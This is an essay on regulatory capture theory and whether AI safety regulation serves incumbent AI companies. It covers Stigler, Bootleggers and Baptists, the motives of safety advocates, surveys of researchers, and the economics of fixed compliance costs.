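# Regulatory capture as a critique of AI safety regulation: why honest safety rules and industry-protecting rules can look alike

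## What regulatory capture is and the two forms it can take

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules that govern it to its own advantage and against the public interest. Political scientists and economists developed the idea by studying American railroads, truckers and airlines, and commentators across the political spectrum have since applied it to banks, oil drillers and drug companies. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) safety regulation often argue that it protects the companies that ask for it, because it raises costs for their rivals, restricts access to AI models and slows development. Defenders reply that a sound safety rule would have much the same effects, since testing costs money whoever requires it and a ban on releasing dangerous models restricts access by design. They argue that these effects alone therefore cannot show capture.

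The dispute is about what we can infer from a rule's effects, and economists were having it long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

### From market failure to Stigler

Economists once assumed that governments regulate to repair markets. Texas Politics' *Public Interest Theory and Market Failure* gives the two textbook cases of market failure. One is natural monopoly, where fixed costs are so high that it makes sense for only one firm to supply a good such as water or electricity. The other is external costs, which fall on people outside the sale. Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called this view the public interest theory and thought it assumed that markets left alone are fragile and that regulating them costs almost nothing.

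If the public interest theory of regulation were right, regulation should be concentrated in industries that have few firms or harm outsiders. According to Posner, some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments controlled prices and entry for airlines, trucks and taxis, and few economists could say what was unusual about those markets. Firms had also often wanted to be regulated. Railroads backed the first Interstate Commerce Act, of 1887, because it banned a kind of price discrimination that was undermining their cartels. American Telephone and Telegraph pressed for state regulation to end competition among telephone companies. Posner conceded that this evidence was not decisive, because other groups had also supported each of these laws.

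George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. The state can coerce, which no private firm can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might seek from that power: a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, limits on substitutes for its product (as butter producers wanted for margarine), and prices fixed by the state.

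Stigler was most interested in control of entry, because it explains why industries so seldom ask for money. His example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners equally well. But a cash subsidy attracts new refiners who take a share of it, a drawback the quota doesn't have. His general hypothesis was that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

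Stigler argued that voters put up with this because objecting isn't worth the effort. Any one scheme costs each voter only a little, and learning about it takes time, while the industry has a great deal at stake. A politician who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to back a more cooperative successor.

Stigler thought the political process tends to give small firms more than the market would. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input, against 3.8 percent for the largest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Their more serious complaint is about his evidence. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found looser limits where railroads carried freight over longer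 distances. Trucks competed with railroads mainly on short hauls, so he took the pattern as a sign of railroad influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, suggest that states with long rail hauls may simply have had fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have set the same limits.

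Stigler would probably have been unmoved, since he held that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and David Moss give a stricter definition in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, gets regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" so that it serves the industry instead. The definition covers both writing laws and applying them, so a legislature can be captured as easily as an agency. They use "industry" as shorthand for a wider set of groups, so a labour union could capture a rule, as could activists who care about safety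 more than the general public does.

Carpenter and Moss's definition first requires an account of the public interest. They don't choose between the obvious candidates, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. They ask only that anyone alleging capture state an account that somebody else could show to be wrong. Someone who says that a safety rule is too strict because of capture therefore has to say how strict it should have been, and why.

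Next, policy must have moved away from that benchmark and toward what the industry wants. And the industry must have meant this to happen and done something to bring it about. That an industry does well out of a rule is, in their words, "deeply insufficient". The benefit could come from coincidence, from a mistake, from an agency's gradual drift, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public perfectly well. Motive won't do either. Writers on capture have often cited a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had set up could be made useful to the railroads. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter shows what one interested observer expected the commission to do, and is no evidence that the commission did it. (Carpenter develops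 the definition into a standard of proof in a chapter of his own.)

A company can influence a regulator without capturing it. It may tell the regulator something true that the regulator didn't know, and the rule may be better for it. Philip Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, criticizes one of the volume's chapters on this point. The chapter measured how often business comments on proposed transport rules prevailed, but, according to Wallach, its data could not separate capture from business winning the argument on the merits. Another chapter, by Christopher Carrigan, covers the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts from the companies they oversaw. Yet the policy that critics blamed on capture, putting energy production first, had broad public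 support, and Carrigan argues that the agency was carrying out its mandate. Capture requires a shift away from what the public wanted, which this case lacks despite the misconduct.

A bad rule is not capture if industry did not influence it. The economist Bruce Yandle collected many such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). One required cars to have catalytic converters, which work only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, so some drivers saved money by using leaded, which ruined the converters. Their cars then polluted more than they would have if regulators had asked for slight changes to the engine instead. Yandle attributed much of the waste in such rules to regulators minimising their own work and risk of error. A simple uniform rule is easier to enforce and leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, even when it is an expensive way to reach the goal. An AI rule could be clumsy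 and costly for the same reason.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse, but the rule still does more good than harm. Critics often argue that a rule should be repealed because industry shaped it, but that follows only if the capture is strong. By these definitions, even a rule that exists only to please an industry can be weakly captured if the public gains on balance.

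Wallach doubts that any case meets this demanding definition without controversy, and Posner, in his contribution to the 2014 book, wondered whether to retire the term altogether. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, uses a much looser definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Two people using different definitions could agree on every fact about a lobbying campaign and still disagree about whether it was capture. The narrow definition seems better for judging an accusation, because under the loose one a firm that talked a regulator out of a foolish rule would be guilty of capture.

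### Rules too strict for rivals, rules too weak for everyone

Carpenter and Moss divide capture into two forms, and public argument about AI tends to run them together.

Entry-barrier capture is the kind Stigler had in mind. Established firms, or incumbents, obtain rules that keep out challengers, the firms trying to enter the market or catch up. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares for four decades. Stigler wrote that by 1971 the board had not admitted a single new trunk (major long-distance) airline since its creation in 1938. Even existing carriers had trouble expanding. Gregory Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act* (2022) describes how Continental Airlines asked in the late 1960s to fly between Denver and San Diego, met eight years of obstruction, and finally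 sued. Senate hearings in 1975 concluded that the board's power over prices and entry should be cut back. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 but kept safety regulation, evidently thinking it could remove the barrier to entry without giving up safety protections.

Carpenter and Moss think this case comes about as close as any American case to meeting their definition. They still call proof of the industry's role "elusive", though Posner records that airlines had supported regulation because they considered open competition excessive.

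In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis is a commonly suspected example. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. This is called preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crash, found that the government had let financial firms pick their preferred regulators, "in what became a race to the weakest supervisor", and that the industry had played a key role in weakening the constraints on itself. The regulators had reasons to be accommodating. Carl Levin, in a U.S. Senate statement, called the Office of Thrift Supervision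 "a feeble regulator" and noted that fees from a single bank, Washington Mutual, made up 12 to 15 percent of its budget.

This evidence must meet the same standard of proof as evidence about entry barriers, even though it looks damning. The OCC (2004) told senators that its rules clarified which state laws applied to national banks, and that it had taken its own steps against predatory lending. The crisis commission also blamed a widely shared faith that markets correct themselves. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a change in prevailing ideas counts as capture only if firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

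Wallach observes that the older theorists would not have recognised corrosive capture as capture, because for them the sign of capture was that an industry *acquired* regulation. He suspects that the new category exists partly so that people who want more regulation can use the word's old authority, as people who wanted less once did. He may well be right about the politics, but firms do sometimes get rules severely weakened, and it is useful to have a name for that.

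The two complaints imply opposite lobbying by the same company. An incumbent that wants to keep challengers out should ask for licences and compulsory tests, defend them against repeal, and resist exemptions for small firms. An incumbent that wants to escape oversight should fight those measures or try to get them postponed, softened or preempted. Heavy spending to kill a safety bill is therefore evidence against the claim that the bill was a barrier built for the company's benefit, and campaigning for a strict bill is evidence against the claim that the industry only ever wants to be left alone. Alliances should differ too. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms unite more easily behind deregulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. The remedy for an entry barrier is usually to remove it, while the remedy for a weakened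 rule is to replace it with a stronger one.

This test is harder to apply than it sounds, mainly because of preemption. A company may publicly support a mild federal law because it would override stricter state laws. The company appears to be asking for regulation, but the effect is less regulation. To classify lobbying, one therefore has to know what rules the company would have faced otherwise. This is one reason researchers have turned to people who saw the lobbying happen. Kevin Wei and colleagues, for example, interviewed experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024).

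### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's 1983 article is famous for explaining why people who ask for the same rule often want it for different reasons. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, expecting to teach regulators economics and to find companies on his side. But many of the regulators already knew economics, and industry representatives were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

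His model for this was a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to deceive each other, or even speak. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that Baptists make the moral case in public, while bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of the profit they expect. The bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to see that the authorities enforce the law.

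One coalition can therefore include both people who sincerely believe in a law and people who support it for the money. The Baptists can be sincere even though the bootleggers profit. Neither the sincerity nor the profit settles whether the law is good, which depends on how Sunday closing affects drinking and everyone else.

Yandle points out that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Bootleggers want limits on competing sellers, but they would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, as Baptists might, because it would hurt bootleggers' own sales. His example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their cleaner western competitors lost their advantage. A limit on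 emissions would have served the goal of clean air without favouring dirty coal, so the choice of scrubbers suggests a bootlegger's influence more than the goal itself does.

The details of a case often don't settle whether it is capture. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, which the agency had tried to do in the 1990s over the industry's opposition. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to make the market harder for new competitors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, writing in the Carpenter and Moss volume, treats the agency's campaign as a case of a public-health agency overcoming industry resistance. Both could be right, each about a different part of the coalition that supported regulation.

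### The terms of AI policy

Arguments about capture in AI focus on a few provisions with technical names. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Preemption, as with mortgages, means that federal law displaces state law, in this case on AI.

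Compute thresholds, limits on open-weight models, and federal preemption can each serve either kind of capture or neither. A low compute threshold subjects challengers to the same rule as incumbents, while a high one exempts the challengers. Limits on open-weight models may keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, but they may also hold back a cheap substitute, and Stigler listed the suppression of substitutes among the things an industry wants from the state. A federal law that preempts state law can replace fifty sets of rules with one good set or with very little regulation.

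## The charge against AI safety advocates and what is known about their motives

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a U.S. Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier and led the field. Licensing is about the plainest form of the entry control that Stigler expected every powerful industry to seek. Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source projects, but critics mostly ignored this.

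Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competition. Going beyond Yandle's model, he also wrote that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because they received salaries or grants for spreading alarm.

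By the autumn, AI scientists were making the charge too. Shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the regulation of their own industry. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that even challengers were asking governments to step in.

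In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state AI bills that he thought were hurting start-ups. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that many start-ups build on Claude, so harming them would make no sense for Anthropic. That is a fair answer about start-ups that pay to use Claude, but it doesn't address those that want to train competing models, which are the firms an entry barrier would hit.

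### The newspaper versions of 2026

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, gave one of the fuller newspaper versions of the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Amodei had written in June that the most powerful AI systems might soon look less like cars and aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials, and had asked for a federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller answered that only rich companies could afford the tests. He wrote that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme, and that restrictions on open models would force their users to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He also counted Amodei's support for controls on chip exports to China as part of the scheme. But he complains that the controls spurred Beijing to build a fiercer rival to American chipmakers, which makes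 them sound more like a policy mistake than a way to shield companies from competition.

In the autumn, writers from across American politics made their own versions of the charge. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, focused on motive, arguing that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly". Matthew Petti (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, blamed the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

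Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down when Legum (2026) published *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* Legum found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development.

Miller and Legum both distrust Amodei, but their criticisms conflict. Miller suspects entry-barrier capture, in which rules crush small competitors, while Legum's worry is closer to corrosive capture, in which rules are toothless. Each could just possibly be right about the essay he had read, since Miller was writing about one from June and Legum about one from September. But a reader who concludes from both articles only that Anthropic is up to something has missed that they accuse the company of different things.

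### The scholarly versions

Academic and think-tank writers make a more careful case that doesn't require accusing anyone of lying. Thomas Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he describes as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The technology is hard to understand, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold much of the power. Metcalf notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation, and that only a few writers have warned about its capture. He describes the harms and injustices that captured rules would probably produce, then reviews and criticises several proposed remedies.

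Metcalf's argument is about the risk of capture. If he is right, lawmakers should look hard at every AI safety rule, but his argument doesn't show whether any particular rule is captured. He also asks whether someone has gained unjustly, while Carpenter and Moss's definition concerns whether policy has moved away from the public interest. Anyone who uses his version therefore has to explain why a company's gain would be unjust. If a testing requirement keeps dangerous models off the market, it is not obvious that a company has wronged anyone by being better prepared for it.

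R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, has published a version of the charge that builds on Yandle. It grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says that it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. But it argues that advocates teach lawmakers to see AI mainly as a source of danger, and that lawmakers who know little about the technology then rely on the industry's experts to write the details. Those experts can define the legal categories so that the costs fall on other firms, while entrepreneurs who haven't entered the market yet have no one to represent them.

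R Street gives two reasons why AI companies would want this. The first is that a company expects costlier rules if it stays out of the process. The second, which R Street thinks is probably more important, is that competition may push companies to seek protection from the state. The lead in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by some 80 percent since 2023. The two motives would produce different lobbying, because a company trying to avoid costlier rules wants milder ones, while a company trying to burden its rivals wants stricter ones.

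R Street concludes that capture "may be a rational strategy" for incumbents. This is a claim about incentives, and R Street gives no example of an AI company that obtained a rule through capture. It would rather leave AI governance to private bodies such as insurers, voluntary standard-setters and firms that rate models for safety, because a rater that certifies bad models would lose credibility and money. But its examples include credit-rating agencies, which show that private rule-makers can also serve the industry. The companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agencies' failures were essential to the crash of 2008.

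Gregory Dickinson makes a still broader case in *Law Proofing the Future*. He traces a cycle from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Because a bad technology law benefits a few companies while everyone shares the burden, he expects the largest companies to shape the law. He would rely mostly on existing general rules, such as those against fraud and negligence. The main difficulty is that courts usually apply such rules after somebody has suffered harm. That works tolerably well for a defamatory chatbot but would work badly for a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay the damages, the kind of harm that worries many supporters of AI safety laws.

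### Three claims in one

The popular charge usually combines three claims: the advocates want the rules for commercial reasons, the rules would favour the advocates' companies, and the rules are therefore bad. Miller makes all three within a few paragraphs. He first suggests "a modicum of skepticism" about the motives of someone with so much money at stake, which is reasonable. He then says that regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. He sets Amodei's motives aside when he turns to the details, and ends by calling rules calibrated to Anthropic's scale "barriers to entry" rather than "public protections".

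Evidence that a company backed a regulation for its own gain doesn't establish that the company gained from it. Companies can misjudge their interests, and legislatures can change bills after companies have lobbied for them. Richard Olney's hopes for the railroad commission, for instance, aren't evidence of what the commission later did.

We also can't confidently infer a company's motive from what it gains. A company that would benefit from a rule has a reason to want it, so the benefit is some evidence of motive. But a company that makes a product people worry about will often be the best prepared for rules on that product, whatever its executives believe.

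Suppose a fire sprinkler manufacturer lobbies for a law requiring sprinklers in every hotel because it will profit from the law. Whether the law is good still depends on how many lives sprinklers save and what they cost. To call the law bad, a critic must also argue that the public loses more from it than it gains. Miller never makes that argument about AI. His analogy is to drug companies that design an approval process so onerous that no generic drug can get through it. That would be scandalous, but only because the process would be stricter than patients' safety requires, since generic drugs still have to work. A rule can be both a barrier to entry and a public protection, as the approval of medicines has long been.

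R Street's version has the same gap. It says that safety legislation creates openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks. That is true, but the case for or against the legislation still depends on how large the risks are, because a rule that would be wasteful against a trivial danger could be worthwhile against a large one. R Street also assumes that the danger is small, without arguing for it, when it describes public concern about AI as a series of "technopanics".

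### Did the warnings come first?

The motive claim is the easiest of the three to test, because people leave records of what they believed. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that these records refute it. He calls several cynical theories "clearly false", including that companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful or to distract people from present harms. He thinks regulatory capture is the most popular of these theories.

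If the warnings were a business strategy, we would expect them to come mainly from people in the industry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

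Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger survey from 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "over half" may not be much of a change. On one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high estimates.

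The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to an adapted version of that question.

Critics have questioned what these numbers measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided that problem by not mentioning extinction in their question. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, partly to find out whether the public debate and the companies' priorities reflected what researchers think. Among other things, they asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the thousands of answers by hand. The team's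 summary, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still write down disinformation or job losses when asked for the biggest worry. More than half of the respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues also thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey does weaken Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people at the companies. His own figures don't establish that claim either, because he gives no matching number for company employees. He doesn't need it, though, because a corporate plot would not explain why thousands of researchers,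 most of them with no AI company to protect, take the danger seriously when asked about it.

Concern about the danger is also different from support for a particular rule. In 2023 the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Their views may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither result shows what researchers think of licences or mandatory tests.

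Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have become prominent campaigners warning about the danger of AI. The third, LeCun, now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton says he left Google in 2023 to speak out. Hinton is therefore a better example of someone who gave up a position to warn others.

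It is hard to see a commercial motive in what many AI safety advocates have done. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit research group. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably forgoing millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". However, the sincerity of these people is little evidence that their former employers are sincere. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but it came with an accusation against Anthropic.

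To judge the executives' motives, we need to know what they said before they had companies. Alexander has found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about the risk from superintelligence between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei had no job in technology. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI, and he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

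He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley remembered that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

This is strong evidence against the crudest form of the charge, because nobody would fake a fear in 2013 to protect a company founded eight years later. Amodei's interest in coordination between companies also predates Anthropic. The story about Hedley is mixed evidence, though. The plan's author meant it seriously, but a colleague judged it by whether it would help beat the competition, so the same company contained a Baptist and something like a bootlegger. When such a company lobbies for a rule, it may not have a single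 motive.

Alexander also argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". R Street thinks capture could be a rational strategy. Even if Alexander is right, companies sometimes pursue dumb strategies.

### Sincere people and the rules that suit them

Alexander has shown, fairly convincingly, that the leading advocates at the companies believe what they say about the danger. Some versions of the charge are consistent with this, because an executive can believe that AI is dangerous and still choose, from the many rules that might reduce the danger, the ones that cost the company least and its rivals most. Sincere proposals for AI safety include testing, licensing, legal liability, limits on computing power and a complete halt. Without lying, a company can support only the proposals it finds acceptable, and Yandle's bootleggers were selective in the same way.

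Financial pressure can also determine which executives and companies keep their influence over the rules, even if no one intends it. Frontier AI companies need enormous investments, and investors expect a return. An executive who pushed for rules that would badly hurt the company might lose investors' support, and a company that stopped making money would no longer be able to compete or influence the rules. A 2013 warning shows what Amodei believed before those pressures existed, but not how he would choose today between two safety rules if the better one threatened Anthropic's revenue.

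Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related point about Alexander himself. Alexander has defended "plan C", in which the more careful AI companies build powerful models as fast as they can and use their lead over less careful rivals to make those models safer. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares this with an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. He finds Alexander's version wise and well meant and the entrepreneur's jingoistic, but writes that in practice they "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good guys rush to get ahead. Alexander would presumably reply that it matters what the winners do with their lead. But even if their intentions are kind, everyone affected would first face the same concentration of power.

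Some safety advocates worry about regulatory capture themselves. In a comment under *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo recalled telling a colleague that regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies, was the most likely scenario, and that this made him seriously question whether their work was helpful. He risked a fortune to warn about AI, so his sincerity is about as well established as anyone's in this debate, but by his own account it did not protect against capture.

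### Turning the suspicion around

The accusers also have financial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. When LeCun accused his competitors of seeking regulatory capture, his employer was giving away open-weight models, which a licensing system might have restricted. If a financial stake discredits Amodei's argument for regulation, it should also discredit their arguments against it.

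The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, collected the views of interest groups that had taken part in 41 regulations and guidance documents at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. She gave them all the same definition of capture and asked whether it fitted the process. Groups involved in the same rulemaking disagreed, and those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say that the process was captured. She suggests that some groups may use the label strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike.

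A captured process does make somebody lose unfairly, so losers should be more likely to report capture, and the pattern doesn't prove that they were wrong. But groups that disagree about the same process under the same definition can't all be right, and Yackee's result suggests that their success or failure influenced their answers. Her evidence comes from food and drug regulation, and nobody seems to have repeated the study for AI. For AI, it probably means that an accusation of capture from someone a rule would hurt deserves about as much trust as praise from someone it would help.

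A company can also use the accusation to escape regulation. If it defeats a useful safety law by calling it capture, and this leaves the public worse off, that could itself be corrosive capture. The worry is plausible, since most of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* named agenda-setting and advocacy as channels of industry influence, and the experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none.

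### Why motive can't settle whether a rule is good

Motive does matter to anyone trying to prove capture, since capture requires intent and they must eventually show what the industry was trying to do. Motive also affects how carefully a company's testimony should be checked. Lawmakers often can't verify what a model can do or how much a safety test costs, and a company with money at stake may give a slanted answer. That is as true of a company that calls a test essential as of a start-up that calls the same test ruinous. In both cases the remedy is to get the information from someone else.

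But a law has the same effects whoever asked for it, so it would make no sense to pass a bill requested by a worried scientist and reject an identical one requested by a greedy executive. Greedy people sometimes ask for useful rules, as the sprinkler manufacturer did, and rules written by sincere people sometimes burden small firms without making anyone safer. Even a senator who was certain of Amodei's sincerity would still have to find out what testing costs a ten-person start-up and whether the tests catch anything.

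## How a safety rule written in good faith can still favour large firms

A safety test costs about the same to run on an AI model whether the developer has ten employees or ten thousand. Someone has to design the test, find people who can carry it out, and write up the results for a regulator. If a company spends F dollars a year on this work and has annual revenue of R dollars, the burden of the rule is F/R, the share of revenue spent on complying.

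Suppose F is $10 million for every developer. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance. A company with revenue of $50 million spends 20 percent, which is more than many companies' profit margins.

This fraction does not depend on the drafter's intentions. A lobbyist who wanted to ruin small developers and an official who wanted only to prevent accidents would both impose a burden of 20 percent if they required the same tests. Miller may well be right that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme, but that would be just as true if the programme's designer had no intention of helping Anthropic.

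Real burdens don't follow F/R exactly. Some compliance costs, such as handling customer complaints, grow with the business. If those costs take a share v of revenue, the total burden is F/R + v, and only the F/R part weighs more heavily on small companies. Exemptions and patchy enforcement can also spare the smallest firms. The economist Francesco Trebbi and his co-authors found that compliance staff's share of the wage bill at American workplaces rises with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then falls.

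Revenue can also be a misleading measure for an AI company. A start-up that trains frontier models may have few customers and a lot of money from investors. If it earns $50 million a year but spends $1 billion, the same $10 million test is 20 percent of its revenue but only 1 percent of its spending. The test is unlikely to decide whether such a company survives, but it could easily do so for one that earns $50 million and spends $45 million.

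### When a rule that costs an incumbent money can still pay

A rule that burdens small companies benefits a large one only if the large one can then sell more or charge more, and earns enough from this to cover its own cost of complying. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. They were writing about antitrust law, where a long-standing concern was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. That is expensive and risky, because the losses come first and the profits may never arrive. Raising competitors' costs is safer. It can increase profits immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market, and the firm doesn't need more money than its competitors. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

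Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small rivals, which take that price as given. Each rival keeps producing until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) equals the price. The dominant firm serves the demand the rivals leave (its residual demand). If a rule raises the rivals' marginal costs, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell as much as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than the rule raises its own average cost.

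In symbols, the dominant firm gains if

ΔMC ÷ [1 + d / ((1 − h) × e)] > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is h. The other two letters are elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to price: d for customers' demand and e for the rivals' supply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dominant firm has half the market, d = 0.5 and e = 2, and that the rule adds $3 to the rivals' cost of each unit. The bracket is then 1.5, so the dominant firm can raise its price by $2 without losing sales. If complying costs it $1 a unit, it gains $1 on each one. If customers are much more willing to do without the product, so that d = 5, the bracket is 6 and the price can rise by only 50 cents, so the firm loses 50 cents on each unit. An incumbent can therefore lose money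 from a rule that raises its rivals' costs three times as much as its own.

This condition concerns costs that rise with each unit sold. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later work, describes Salop and Scheffman's model as one of variable costs for that reason. The $10 million test is a fixed cost. A rival that has already paid for its test has no reason to charge more for each query to its model, so it holds down the incumbent's price as much as before. The incumbent gains only if the cost of testing makes a rival close or keeps a new one from starting.

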